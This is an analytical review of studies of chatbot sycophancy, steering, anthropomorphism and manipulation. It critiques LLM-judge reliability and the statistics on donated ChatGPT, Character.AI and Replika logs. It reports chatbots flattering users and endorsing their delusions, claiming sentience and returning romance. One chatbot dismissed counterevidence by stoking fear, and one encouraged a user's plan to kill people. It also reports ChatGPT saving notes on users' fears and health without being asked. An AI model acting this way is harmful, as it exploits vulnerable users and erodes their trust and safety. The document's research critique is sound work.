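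An overall kappa also hides large differences between codes. For each code below, the check covered 20 messages.

| Code for the chatbot's message | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by the human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 | .90 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 | .89 |
| Gives positive affirmation | 18 | 15 | .50 |
| Summarizes what the user said | 9 | 3 | .36 |
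| Facilitates self-harm | 10 | 3 | .30 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | .25 |
| Ascribes grand significance | 13 | 4 | .24 |
| Expresses platonic affinity | 6 | 1 | .03 |
| Claims that others admire the user | 2 | 0 | .00 |

In their main text, Moore and colleagues single out "misrepresenting abilities" as a weak code, with a kappa of .08. Calculated from the counts in their appendix, its kappa is .25, and three other codes have lower values. The exact order means little with 20 messages per code. If the judge had caught one more real case of "platonic affinity", that code's kappa would have risen from .03 to .24.

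The broad pattern is still useful, but the percentages are more reliable for some codes than for others. Humans nearly always confirmed the judge's flags for romantic interest and claims of sentience, but rejected most of its flags for grand significance. They also agreed poorly with one another on grand significance (.17), so the code's definition may be as much at fault as the judge.

The judge's 100% accuracy for "dismisses counterevidence" is based on 20 messages that the researchers checked. None reached the judge's cutoff, and the human majority found no cases either. The check therefore doesn't show whether the judge was right about the 6,145 messages it flagged for this code in the full logs.

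### Why the check sample doesn't give the error rate

Half of the check sample was chosen because the judge had already flagged it. This is a sensible way to find enough examples of each code, but it makes the sample very different from the logs as a whole.

The random half of the sample represents the full logs better. Of its 280 messages, the judge flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25, with 19 flagged by both. Humans therefore confirmed 39% of the judge's flags in this half, compared with 61% in the whole sample. The judge also flagged about twice as many messages as the humans did. If that held across the logs, the published percentages would on average be about double what human readers would report. But the judge applies some codes very well and others very badly, so halving every figure would not give reliable estimates.

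The sample is even less informative about cases the judge missed. If one message in four contained some behavior and the judge caught none of it, a random sample of ten messages would still include no examples about 6% of the time. If the behavior occurred once in a thousand messages, a sample of ten would almost never include it.

Researchers can better check a judge's labels by sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately and weighting each group by its share of the log. If the judge flags 20% of messages, and readers find the behavior in 60% of the flagged sample and 2% of the unflagged sample, the corrected rate is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 13.6%. The unflagged sample has to be large because it represents most of the log, so even a small share of missed cases affects the corrected rate.

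### When the behavior is rare

The judge's errors distort prevalence estimates most when the behavior is rare, as many of the most alarming chatbot behaviors are. Suppose 100 messages in a log of 10,000 contain a certain kind of emotional threat, a prevalence of 1%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the judge catches 80 of them. With a specificity of 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 messages, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged messages, about 14%, are correctly flagged. A study that reported the raw count would put the prevalence at 5.75% instead of 1%.

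This judge would classify about 95% of all messages correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly. If researchers tested the same judge on a set in which half the messages contained threats, 94% of its flags would be correct, solely because threats would make up a larger share of the messages.

Two members of Moore's team read every message the judge had flagged for the two most sensitive user codes. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). These rates are far higher than 14% because the cutoff of 9 was so strict. Users wrote about 200,000 messages, and a judge with 95% specificity would have wrongly flagged almost 10,000 of them for suicidal thoughts, but this one wrongly flagged 12. In the small check sample, humans had confirmed 8 of 10 flagged messages for each code, which was close to the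 full result for suicidal thoughts but too high for violent thoughts.

Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but doesn't find cases that were never flagged. The researchers point out that people often use euphemisms for suicide. A veiled message may have scored 6 and gone unread, so the count of 69 messages is best treated as a minimum.

The team doesn't report a similar full reading of the chatbots' replies. The judge flagged 106 replies as facilitating self-harm, and humans confirmed only 3 of the 10 in the check sample. In one disputed reply, the chatbot told the user that he would one day help resurrect a human body. The judge and one rater labeled this as encouraging self-harm, but the other two raters disagreed. The reply is disturbing, but it isn't clearly about the user's own death.

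### Five hard cases

If a chatbot playing a vampire at the user's request says, "I love you, and I ache when you leave," the message counts as romantic interest in the codebook of Moore and colleagues, because that code explicitly covers role-play. It would probably also count as a claim of sentience, since "I love you" is one of the listed examples and the definition makes no exception for role-play. It shouldn't count as delusional, because that code excludes fiction. But the judge sees only three earlier messages, so if the user set up the role-play fifty messages ago, the judge has no evidence that the message is fiction. Excluding all role-play would also be a mistake, because one participant started out writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

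Irony is hard to code, even in the codebook's own examples. One example of a user treating the chatbot as sentient is an excited message about a language model that can't find words for how it "feels" (quotation marks in the original). The user may well have been sincere, but another reader could take it as a joke. In the check sample, the judge scored a reply containing "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship, but two of the three raters disagreed.

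Suppose a chatbot ends an evening with "Sleep well, I enjoyed talking with you." This shouldn't match the code for platonic affinity, which excludes routine pleasantries, but it might match the sentience code because the chatbot says it enjoyed something. The companion chatbot's midnight plea would also match the sentience code. A harmless goodbye and that plea could therefore get the same label, because none of the 28 codes covers what a chatbot does when someone tries to leave.

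In another study, Karnam and colleagues code a ChatGPT reply as "steering" if it ends with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They then use GPT-4o to classify whether the user went along with it. This definition covers both "Shall I also plan your weekend?" and "Which country do you pay tax in?", although ChatGPT may need the tax information to answer the user. A whole conversation counts as successfully steered if the user goes along even once, so longer conversations are more likely to count. If users had a 10% chance of going along in each turn, independent of other turns, 19% of two-turn conversations and 65% of ten-turn conversations would count.

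For steering, two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 83.4% on a sample of 262 turns, while GPT-4o had an accuracy of 75%, which is not corrected for chance. The researchers treat the two figures as close and conclude that the task was almost as hard for humans as for the model. That comparison favors the model because more than half of all turns got the label "no steering attempt". A judge that always gave that label would score well above zero on accuracy but have a kappa of zero.

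Moore and colleagues code a reflective summary, such as "It sounds like you felt ignored at the meeting," as sycophancy when the user hasn't asked for it. Therapists use the same technique to show that they are listening, and a summary can be accurate without flattering anyone. The code makes more sense in these logs, where chatbots often restated an idea and then inflated it into a discovery, but a separate code covers the inflation. The raters weren't sure what counted. In one case, all three rejected a summary the judge had flagged, and on review the team thought the judge might have been right.

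### From a coded message to manipulation

Moore and colleagues mostly measure sycophancy, expressions of attachment, claims of sentience and replies to people in crisis. Karnam and colleagues measure steering and humanlike language, including a chatbot's use of "I". These codes are useful because readers can apply them to the words on the page, but none of them is a code for manipulation. To call a coded message manipulative, someone still has to show that the chatbot was pushing the user toward a belief or an action by exploiting emotion, attachment or false belief.

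A chatbot's claim of sentience meets only part of the standard for manipulation. If the chatbot says it felt proud of a user's exam result, it may give her a false belief, but it isn't using that belief to get her to do anything, as it would be if it said it would be lonely unless she stayed. To code a compliment as sycophantic, a reader has to judge whether the work deserved it. To code it as manipulative, the reader also has to show what the flattery was leading the user to do. A follow-up question usually doesn't qualify, because the user can recognize the offer and decline it.

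Researchers could skip these steps and ask people whether a chatbot was manipulative, as Contro and colleagues did with their simulated conversations. Seven paid annotators, who had passed a test on the definitions, rated each conversation on a seven-point scale. They agreed more about whether a conversation was manipulative than about which tactics it used. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was .61 for manipulation in general. For individual tactics, it ranged from .59 for peer pressure to .17 for negging, which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that they can feel better by complying.

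Coders can easily disagree about how to apply the definitions. Fear enhancement, for example, means drawing attention to a frightening consequence of not complying and intensifying the fear. A doctor who describes lung cancer to a smoker does much the same. To tell the two apart, a coder has to know whether the danger is real and whether the speaker exaggerated it, and may not be able to determine either from a transcript. Contro and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of manipulation.

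LLM judges did fairly well at deciding whether a conversation was manipulative in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96% of the conversations that annotators had called manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. But the researchers had asked the chatbot to be manipulative in most of the conversations tested, and manipulation is presumably much rarer in ordinary logs. They expect large-scale monitoring of real conversations to produce too many false alarms. Moore and colleagues likewise recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any percentage from an LLM judge.

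A narrower code would make the argument easier to check. To count a chatbot's pleas for users to stay, for instance, researchers could look only at replies to users who have just said they are leaving, and count those in which the chatbot expresses distress, blames the user or makes a threat. They could exclude plain goodbyes, practical reminders and games the user had set up, and show the judge model the whole conversation so that it could identify such games. If these pleas were rare, people could read every flagged reply, as Moore and colleagues did with the messages about suicide, and also a large sample of the unflagged replies to farewells.

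## Logs donated by recruited users

Researchers can also recruit chatbot users regardless of whether the chatbot has ever troubled them. Their logs include plenty of ordinary use, so they are a better guide to how often something happens than logs from people who report harm. Two studies are most relevant. Karnam and colleagues coded part of ChatGPT's behavior in InVivoGPT, a set of 300 histories that donors obtained through their right of access. A study of Character.AI surveyed 1,131 users and collected chats from 237 of them, but it looked mainly at what the users were doing and how they felt.

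### Following ChatGPT's suggestions

Karnam and colleagues examined whether users went along when ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information. ChatGPT made no such suggestion in 57.1% of turns. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and did not follow one in 24.6%, so they went along with about 43% of the suggestions ChatGPT made.

Among conversations with more than one turn, 30.1% contained at least one followed suggestion, 30.2% contained only suggestions that the user passed over, and 39.7% contained no suggestions. The average conversation had six turns. If users had followed suggestions at an even rate of 18.3% per turn, about 70% of six-turn conversations would have contained at least one followed suggestion. The actual share is less than half of that, so the followed suggestions must be concentrated in a minority of conversations, presumably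 the long ones.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether users were treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of advisor conversations. The researchers think people may be more willing to follow suggestions when a conversation is personal or emotional. Role-play, which made up 43% of the companion conversations, may also explain some of the difference. A chatbot that narrates an adventure and ends with "What do you do next?" counts as steering under this definition, and the user has to answer to continue the game.

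GPT-4o produced no usable labels for 246 of the 138,231 conversations, in some cases because they were too long for it to process. Excluding them hardly affects the averages, but it removes some of the longest conversations in the collection, where heavy attachment to the chatbot would be most likely to appear.

### The rise after GPT-4o

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards the share rose to almost 50%. Longer conversations alone would raise this share, because a conversation counts if the user followed even one suggestion, and Karnam and colleagues report that conversations with steering grew longer after GPT-4o came out.

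Longer conversations probably can't explain the whole rise, though. If the chance per turn had stayed the same, conversations would have had to become about six times as long to raise the share from 11% to 50%. The chance per turn would have had to rise from about 2% to 11% if conversations had stayed at six turns. Most likely, both the length and the chance per turn went up.

A count per turn would settle this. The researchers charted the average share of each donor's turns in which the donor followed a suggestion, and they report a shift after GPT-4o. But the percentages they give, 11% before and almost 50% after, are for conversations. They also write that conversations with no suggestion remained the majority throughout. This can't be right if almost half contained a followed suggestion and many others contained one that the user ignored, so they probably meant turns. An increase per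 turn therefore looks likely, but they don't report its size.

On companion apps, too, the measured rate depends on whether a study counts conversations or messages. In donated Replika and Character.AI chats, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of overreliance on the chatbot in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of user messages.

Even a clear rise per turn wouldn't prove that the new model caused it, because donors were also using ChatGPT for different things. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share of role-play was 186% higher. The early months also include only early adopters, who may respond to suggestions differently from people who joined later. A stronger test would compare the same donors, on the same topics, before and after the switch.

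### Helpful and unhelpful follow-up questions

Some follow-up questions help the user, and researchers disagree about whether it is better for a chatbot to ask more of them. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, treat them as a safeguard, because a chatbot that asks a distressed person questions is doing more than going along with the person's feelings. In one part of their study, 110 people chatted with a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. The chatbot gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, which Chu and colleagues regard as a loss. Under the definition that Karnam and colleagues use, the same change would count as less steering.

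Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much medicine to give a child with a fever. If ChatGPT replies, "How old is she, and what does she weigh?", the question helps the parent because the dose depends on the answer. Asking "Want to hear three fever myths most parents still believe?" does little except keep the conversation going. An offer to make a chart of the next few doses falls somewhere between, because the parent may find the chart useful, but the company gets a longer session either way.

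To separate these cases, a coder could ask whether ChatGPT needed the information to answer properly and whether the offer would help with what the user came to do. Timing is also useful evidence, because an offer made after the user has written "thanks, that's everything" is harder to defend as part of the task. If ChatGPT ends nearly every reply with an offer, whatever the topic, that suggests a general habit but doesn't show what causes it.

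Whether a user accepts an offer is a poor test of its value. People accept offers that waste their time and turn down good ones because they already have what they need. Conversation length isn't much better. Karnam and colleagues found that steered conversations ran longer and concluded that successful steering encourages deeper interactions. But a user can't follow a suggestion without sending another message, so each followed suggestion makes the conversation longer by definition. Long conversations also give ChatGPT more chances to suggest something. To find out whether suggestions keep people talking longer, someone would have to switch the suggestions off for some users at random.

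### More humanlike language

Karnam and colleagues also looked for anthropomorphism, here meaning language that presents or treats the chatbot as humanlike. They found it in 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages and 22.5% of users' messages.

These figures cover some very mild behavior. Of the flagged ChatGPT messages, 66.8% made "personhood claims", such as using the word "I", and 36.6% expressed an inner state, such as being glad. Another 9.3% tried to build a relationship, for example by saying sorry about what a user was going through. These categories overlap, and they make up about 31%, 17% and 4% of all ChatGPT's messages. Only the last two matter much for a study of manipulation, and most of those messages are probably ordinary politeness. Of the flagged user messages, 71.7% contained "you" or "your", so "can you fix this formula?" would count.

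The trend in humanlike language is more informative than its level. From mid-2024 to the end of the data, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from 30% to around 60%, while the users' share stayed between 20% and 30%. If ChatGPT had been copying the tone of chattier users, we would expect both shares to rise. A change in the product is therefore a more plausible explanation for this rise than for steering, although the researchers don't show whether ChatGPT expressed more feelings or just said "I" more often.

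Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns in which ChatGPT used humanlike language, compared with 20% of other turns. Warm language may encourage people to disclose more, but it is at least as likely that someone who writes about a divorce both discloses more and gets a more sympathetic reply.

Companion use grew over the same period. Around 40% of donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in May 2024, and nearly 70% did so in a month by mid-2025. But companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns. They make up 14.2% of all turns when donors and years are pooled, which suggests that a few heavy users account for much of the companion talk. Companion talk was more common in spoken turns (35.2%) than in typed and other turns (13.7%).

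### Notes about users' hopes and fears

A chatbot that remembers its users has more information it could use if it tries to influence them. ChatGPT exports have no separate file for the notes ChatGPT saves about a user, but the conversation file records each time it saves one. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the conversation histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors for these records and recovered 2,050 notes about 65 of them.

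ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without any request that the researchers could detect, such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found nearly the same share among donors in other countries.

About half of the notes (52%) recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One described a user as afraid of failure, especially in big career decisions. Another described a user who sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. A third described someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and doctors were hard to reach. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks, but 35% of donors had health details in their notes.

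ChatGPT could use such personal details to support someone or to manipulate them. Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT stored, not how it later used the notes, so their findings don't show that it exploited anyone's fears. The notes make it easier to study whether it did, because researchers know when ChatGPT saved each one. They could look for later replies that bring up a stored fear or loneliness unprompted, and check whether ChatGPT was pressing the user to do something at the time.

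Wrong notes could mislead ChatGPT about the person it is talking to. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the current conversation or in earlier notes. The researchers report this as 84% of notes being directly grounded in what users said, which seems to overstate what they measured, because a note can reuse most of a person's words and still get the meaning wrong. When they compared notes only with the message that triggered them, the average fell to 47%.

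In the better of the two tests, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the same material. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Many of the errors may be harmless. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

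*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is the study people are most likely to cite when arguing that companion chatbots harm people. The researchers surveyed adults in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three of its characters. Participants donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages.

Companionship was much more common in the chats than the survey suggested. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave it as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". Among donors, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation, but they contributed about 20 sessions each, so a 12.5% chance per session would be enough to produce that figure. The counts per session are stronger evidence. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play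 in 68.0%.

(One figure doesn't fit. Among people who had not named companionship as their main use, only 47.8% are supposed to have had a companionship conversation. For that to be consistent with 92.9% overall, about 86% of donors would have to have named companionship, and nothing else in the study suggests this.)

The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging, each answered on a seven-point scale. They compared people who used chatbots for companionship with people who didn't, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status, length of membership and how intensively people used the chatbots.

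| How the researchers identified companionship use | Estimated difference in well-being | Stronger with more intensive use? |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose chosen in the survey | −0.48 | Yes |
| User's own description of the relationship | −0.32 | No |
| Share of donated sessions about companionship | −0.27 | No clear evidence |

The first two figures seem to be points on the seven-point scale, so people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower. Single people scored lower by nearly the same amount (0.47). The third figure is a change in a share, not a difference between two groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. All three point in the same direction, so the link is unlikely to be an accident of one survey question. The claim that the link gets worse with intensive use has weaker support, because this pattern appears with only one of the three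 measures.

The link between companionship use and lower well-being doesn't show that the chatbots made anyone unhappy, because the researchers surveyed each person only once and can't tell which came first. Suppose a man's wife dies, his well-being drops to 3, and he starts talking to a chatbot every night. If the chatbot helps and his well-being rises to 3.5, he is still well below the survey average of about 4.8. He counts as a companionship user with low well-being, and people like him would produce a negative link even if the chatbot had helped all of them.

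Two of the six well-being questions make the problem worse. One asks whether people feel lonely, and another whether they have people who support them. Lonely people are exactly the ones we would expect to look for a companion, so the study would probably find some link even if companion chatbots had no effect at all. In a model that took account of how many close friends and relatives people had, the gap of 0.48 shrank to 0.22. (That model left out how intensively people used the chatbots, which may account for part of the change.)

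The study also found that people who used the chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being. The difference was about as large as the smaller estimates of how much lower well-being was among companionship users. Both results come from the same survey, and the researchers say they can't establish cause. The companionship result is therefore no stronger as proof of harm than this one is as proof of benefit. The researchers suggest following people over time or randomly assigning them to use chatbots for companionship or for something else.

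Publicity for the study was less consistent about this. Stanford University (2026) described the link as a correlation, but *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), suggests a causal effect in its headline. The university also wrote that companies deliberately engineer chatbots to keep people talking. That may be true, but the study didn't test it and had no access to Character.AI's design decisions.

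A more basic limit for studying manipulation is that the researchers didn't code what the chatbots did. They had one model summarize the user's purpose in each session and another sort the summaries into four kinds of use. When they measured how much people disclosed, they told the model to ignore the chatbot's replies. A character might have begged a user to stay, or told her that her friends didn't understand her, and the model would still have classified the session as companionship. The messages are presumably still on the team's servers, so someone could code the replies.

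Some users said in the survey how they thought the chatbots had affected them. One wrote that the characters helped with panic attacks better than people do. Another said she no longer talked to her husband, and a third said they had stopped making friends. These users know things about their lives that transcripts don't show, but they can't tell how they would have felt without the chatbot.

### How companion chatbots answer distress

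Chu and colleagues coded the chatbots' side of donated companion chats. They started with 553 donated transcripts and dropped any that were too short or consisted of role-play unrelated to the user's real life, which left 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five groups, such as distress about an event, inner distress or a strongly held belief. It sorted each reply into one of seven, including practical help, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and a combined group for pushback, setting boundaries and referring the person elsewhere. The team then estimated how likely each app was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

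Replika mostly asked questions and expressed care. Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users write the characters and the estimate averages over all of them. When users expressed inner distress, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question, while Character.AI was 7 points more likely to agree with the user's belief. Neither difference passed the researchers' stricter test, which accounts for the few differences that dozens of comparisons will produce by chance.

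These chatbots may have challenged users much more often than the low measured rate indicates, because the model found only about a third of the replies that human raters had classified as pushback, boundaries or referrals.

Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain observed behavior. The method describes only the goals the chatbot acts as if it has, and they say it can't reveal what a company trained the chatbot to do.

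### WildChat and the observer effect

Donated logs are hard to get, so a public collection would be useful if it worked as well. WildChat, collected from users of a free service who knew their chats would be shared, is much larger than any donated collection discussed here. Karnam and colleagues compared it with InVivoGPT. They also randomly selected 300 frequent WildChat users who would have met InVivoGPT's entry requirements.

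| Average | All WildChat users | Frequent WildChat users | InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Hours per conversation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Active time in days | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |

The usual comparison, 6.0 turns in InVivoGPT against 1.7 in WildChat, is slightly unfair because InVivoGPT admitted only regular users. Among similar WildChat users, the figure is 2.6. The difference in hours is far larger. InVivoGPT conversations spanned 16.6 hours on average, so donors must have been returning to old conversations after hours or days, which frequent WildChat users rarely did.

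One possible reason is the observer effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is recording them. A person who knows that strangers will read the chat may ask for help with a cover letter but not mention the panic attack before the last interview. InVivoGPT largely avoids this problem, since donors had typed most of their messages before they heard of the study. People could still decline to donate, or delete chats first, so privacy concerns affect which logs researchers receive.

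The comparison doesn't measure the observer effect, however, because the two services differ in other ways. People may use a free website for quick questions and keep long-running projects and personal matters in their own ChatGPT account. WildChat may also miscount its users. According to Amani and colleagues, public collections like it distinguish users only by scrambled identifiers, so someone whose identifier changes may appear as two people with short histories.

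Short conversations are weak evidence about manipulation that depends on a relationship. A chatbot can flatter someone in its first reply, but it can exploit an attachment only after one has formed. WildChat could be missing half of all companion-style pressure, and no one could tell from the dataset alone. To measure the observer effect properly, researchers could ask donors for a second export a few months after the first and compare what each person typed to the same chatbot before and after learning that researchers would read it.

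## Logs donated by people who report harm

Logs donated by people who say a chatbot harmed them contain exchanges far more extreme than most in a collection like InVivoGPT. Researchers can use these logs to follow a crisis message by message, but not to estimate how common such crises are. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one collection of 19 logs, which Moore and colleagues gathered through their online survey and the Human Line Project.

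### The 19 participants and their logs

The team left out logs that showed no signs of delusional thinking, which is why delusions appear in all 19 logs. The useful findings are about what the chatbots did while people were having delusions.

The collection contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, though Stanford HAI described it as "19 real conversations". The largest participant log accounts for 31% of the messages, and the two largest make up nearly half. Five people gave only one conversation each. Across the collection, the median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

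About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, so the findings are mostly about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Only four or five participants gave their age and gender (the count differs between the text and the appendix), too few to describe the group.

Nine logs included pseudoscientific theories, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Six people developed rituals, such as a coded greeting to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Four thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One participant came to believe he had invented a way to travel faster than light. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

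Most of this material is good evidence that the exchanges took place in the order shown. Eleven logs, containing 94% of the messages, included the time of each message and the name of the model. The other eight were PDF or Word files without this information, and Word files are easy to edit.

### Flattery, sentience and affection

Moore and colleagues report that, averaged over participants, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages received at least one of six sycophancy codes. The table gives the same average for individual codes and the number of logs in which each behavior occurred at least five times.

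| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Logs with at least five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 19 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 19 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 19 |
| Summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 19 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 19 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 18 |
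| Expressed platonic affinity | 10.8% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 17 |
| Claimed that others admire the user | 3.6% | 15 |
| Dismissed counterevidence | 2.7% | 16 |

Praise and encouragement account for most of the 70%. Summaries are the most common form of sycophancy according to the paper's text, but they rank third in its table. The code for praise covers "You're on the right track" and plain reassurance, which chatbots also give when helping people fix a spreadsheet. Moore and colleagues coded no logs from untroubled users for comparison, so we don't know whether 70% is high or normal for GPT-4o. They could find out by applying the same codes to a collection of ordinary logs.

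The "grand significance" code is more specific to these conversations. For example, one chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes multibillion-dollar intellectual property. But human readers rejected most of the judge's flags for this code, so the 37.5% figure is probably too high.

The claim that over 45% of all messages "show signs of delusions" covers eight codes, including one for themes such as awakening and consciousness and one for false claims about what the chatbot can do. A chatbot's promise to keep a secret therefore counts as a sign of delusion. Under the narrower codes, which require earnest endorsement of an implausible belief, users endorsed one in 15.5% of their messages and chatbots in 29.4% of theirs. A long reply has more room for an implausible claim than a short prompt does, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots were more deluded.

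Participants and chatbots both expressed affection. The paper gives a figure of 19 out of 19 because romantic messages occur in every log. Elsewhere, it gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest as 15 out of 19, which matches the number who did so in at least five messages. The lower figure is safer to quote because the judge could easily have mislabeled one or two messages in a log of thousands.

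Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. The first number seems to be a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Roughly 23% of the chatbots' messages in the pooled logs are romantic, so by the study's own formula, about half of all three-message stretches should contain at least one (1 − 0.77³ = 54%). A probability of one half can't grow sevenfold, but multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability to about 90%. So the chatbots nearly always returned the affection, but the change from their usual behavior was much smaller than a 7.4-fold increase in probability.

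A user's declaration of love tends to come in the middle of a romantic conversation, when the chatbot may already have been affectionate for an hour. To see whether the chatbot was responding to the declaration, researchers would have to compare its messages just before and just after the declaration.

Some individual logs come very close to manipulation. One participant discussing AI sentience showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. This response used fear and a false belief to discredit the people who might have corrected that belief. "Dismissed counterevidence" is one of the rarest codes in the table, at 2.7%, which is a good reason not to rank behaviors by how often they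 occur.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Moore and colleagues also looked at how the chatbots responded to the 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages that they had confirmed by hand.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

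The rows overlap because a chatbot can sympathize with someone and talk them out of acting, or change its position from one reply to the next. The body of the paper gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence, but the chart caption and the project's web page both give 33.3%. The 17% is probably an error, since it is the rounded figure for discouraging violence.

These percentages represent small numbers of messages. Based on the formula, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 7 of the 69 suicidal messages and violence after about 28 of the 82 violent ones. Only three participants had five or more suicidal messages, and two had five or more violent ones, so the results could depend heavily on how chatbots responded to two or three people.

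Only the judge labeled the chatbots' replies, and in the check sample human readers agreed with just 3 of its 10 flags for facilitating violence. At that rate, about 8 of the 28 cases here would be correct. The true number is probably higher, because a reply to someone who has just threatened violence is more likely to be about violence than flagged replies in general. With only 28 cases, the team could have read them all.

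In at least one case, there is little doubt that the chatbot encouraged violence. A participant believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it with her beside him.

Long logs are especially useful for studying safeguards, because a researcher can see how the same chatbot answered the same person at message 20 and at message 2,000. Moore and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken over long conversations because romance and claims of sentience are more common in longer chats, but people may have different kinds of conversations when they chat for longer. They don't report whether replies to suicidal messages got worse as a conversation went on, which would have been hard to show with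 69 messages from a few people. *DelusionEval* provides better support. Moore and colleagues replayed parts of the logs to other models and found that failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the models were given 350 more earlier messages.

### Do romantic messages prolong conversations?

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, which is the most striking result for anyone who suspects chatbots of keeping users talking. Moore and colleagues mostly leave the cause open, but they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", a causal claim their method can't support.

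For each code, the team took every message that could carry it and counted how many messages were left in the conversation. They then fitted this regression:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The result of interest is b. Converted back from logarithms, it gives how many times longer the rest of the conversation is when the message has the code. The last term is meant to adjust for the message's position, since more of the conversation remains after an early message than after a late one.

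However, the appendix defines this position as a fraction of the whole conversation, which researchers can calculate only once they know its total length. The number of messages remaining is the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come. If two messages are both at the halfway point, the one with more messages after it must come from the longer conversation.

Suppose a participant has a 2,000-message romance with a chatbot and a 40-message chat about taxes. Halfway through, the romance has 1,000 messages left and the tax chat has 20. The regression would associate romantic messages with 50 times as many remaining messages, even if no romantic message had kept the participant talking longer.

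Comparing messages within a conversation also reveals little, because the fraction completed already determines how many messages are left, and the code adds almost no information. The published result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages occur in conversations that are more than twice as long overall. The same is true of the other codes in this analysis, including claims of sentience, which the team links to conversations about 50% longer (the paper says "50% as long", presumably by mistake).

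The regression also doesn't adjust for who was talking, so a single participant who loved the chatbot and never started a new chat could push the estimate up. Long conversations count for more, since one of 5,000 messages enters the calculation thousands of times and one of 14 messages only a few times. The team's margins of error allow for having many messages from the same person, but differences between people can still distort the estimate itself.

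### Other reasons for the longer conversations

Even if a chatbot's "I love you" keeps some people talking, others may have been absorbed in the chatbot before it said so. Romantic role-play is also a long form of conversation. And romance may emerge only after a few hundred messages, so that short chats end before it can.

Romantic messages from the user also predict long conversations, and those messages are not a tactic of the chatbot. This suggests that romance is at least partly a marker of the kind of conversation that tends to be long.

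The conversations may also be long because ChatGPT keeps each chat separate. Participants worried that "their" chatbot would disappear when they opened a new chat, and some devised rituals to carry its personality across. Someone with that fear could stay in one chat for weeks, making it very long even if they spent no more time with ChatGPT than a person who opens a new chat for every question.

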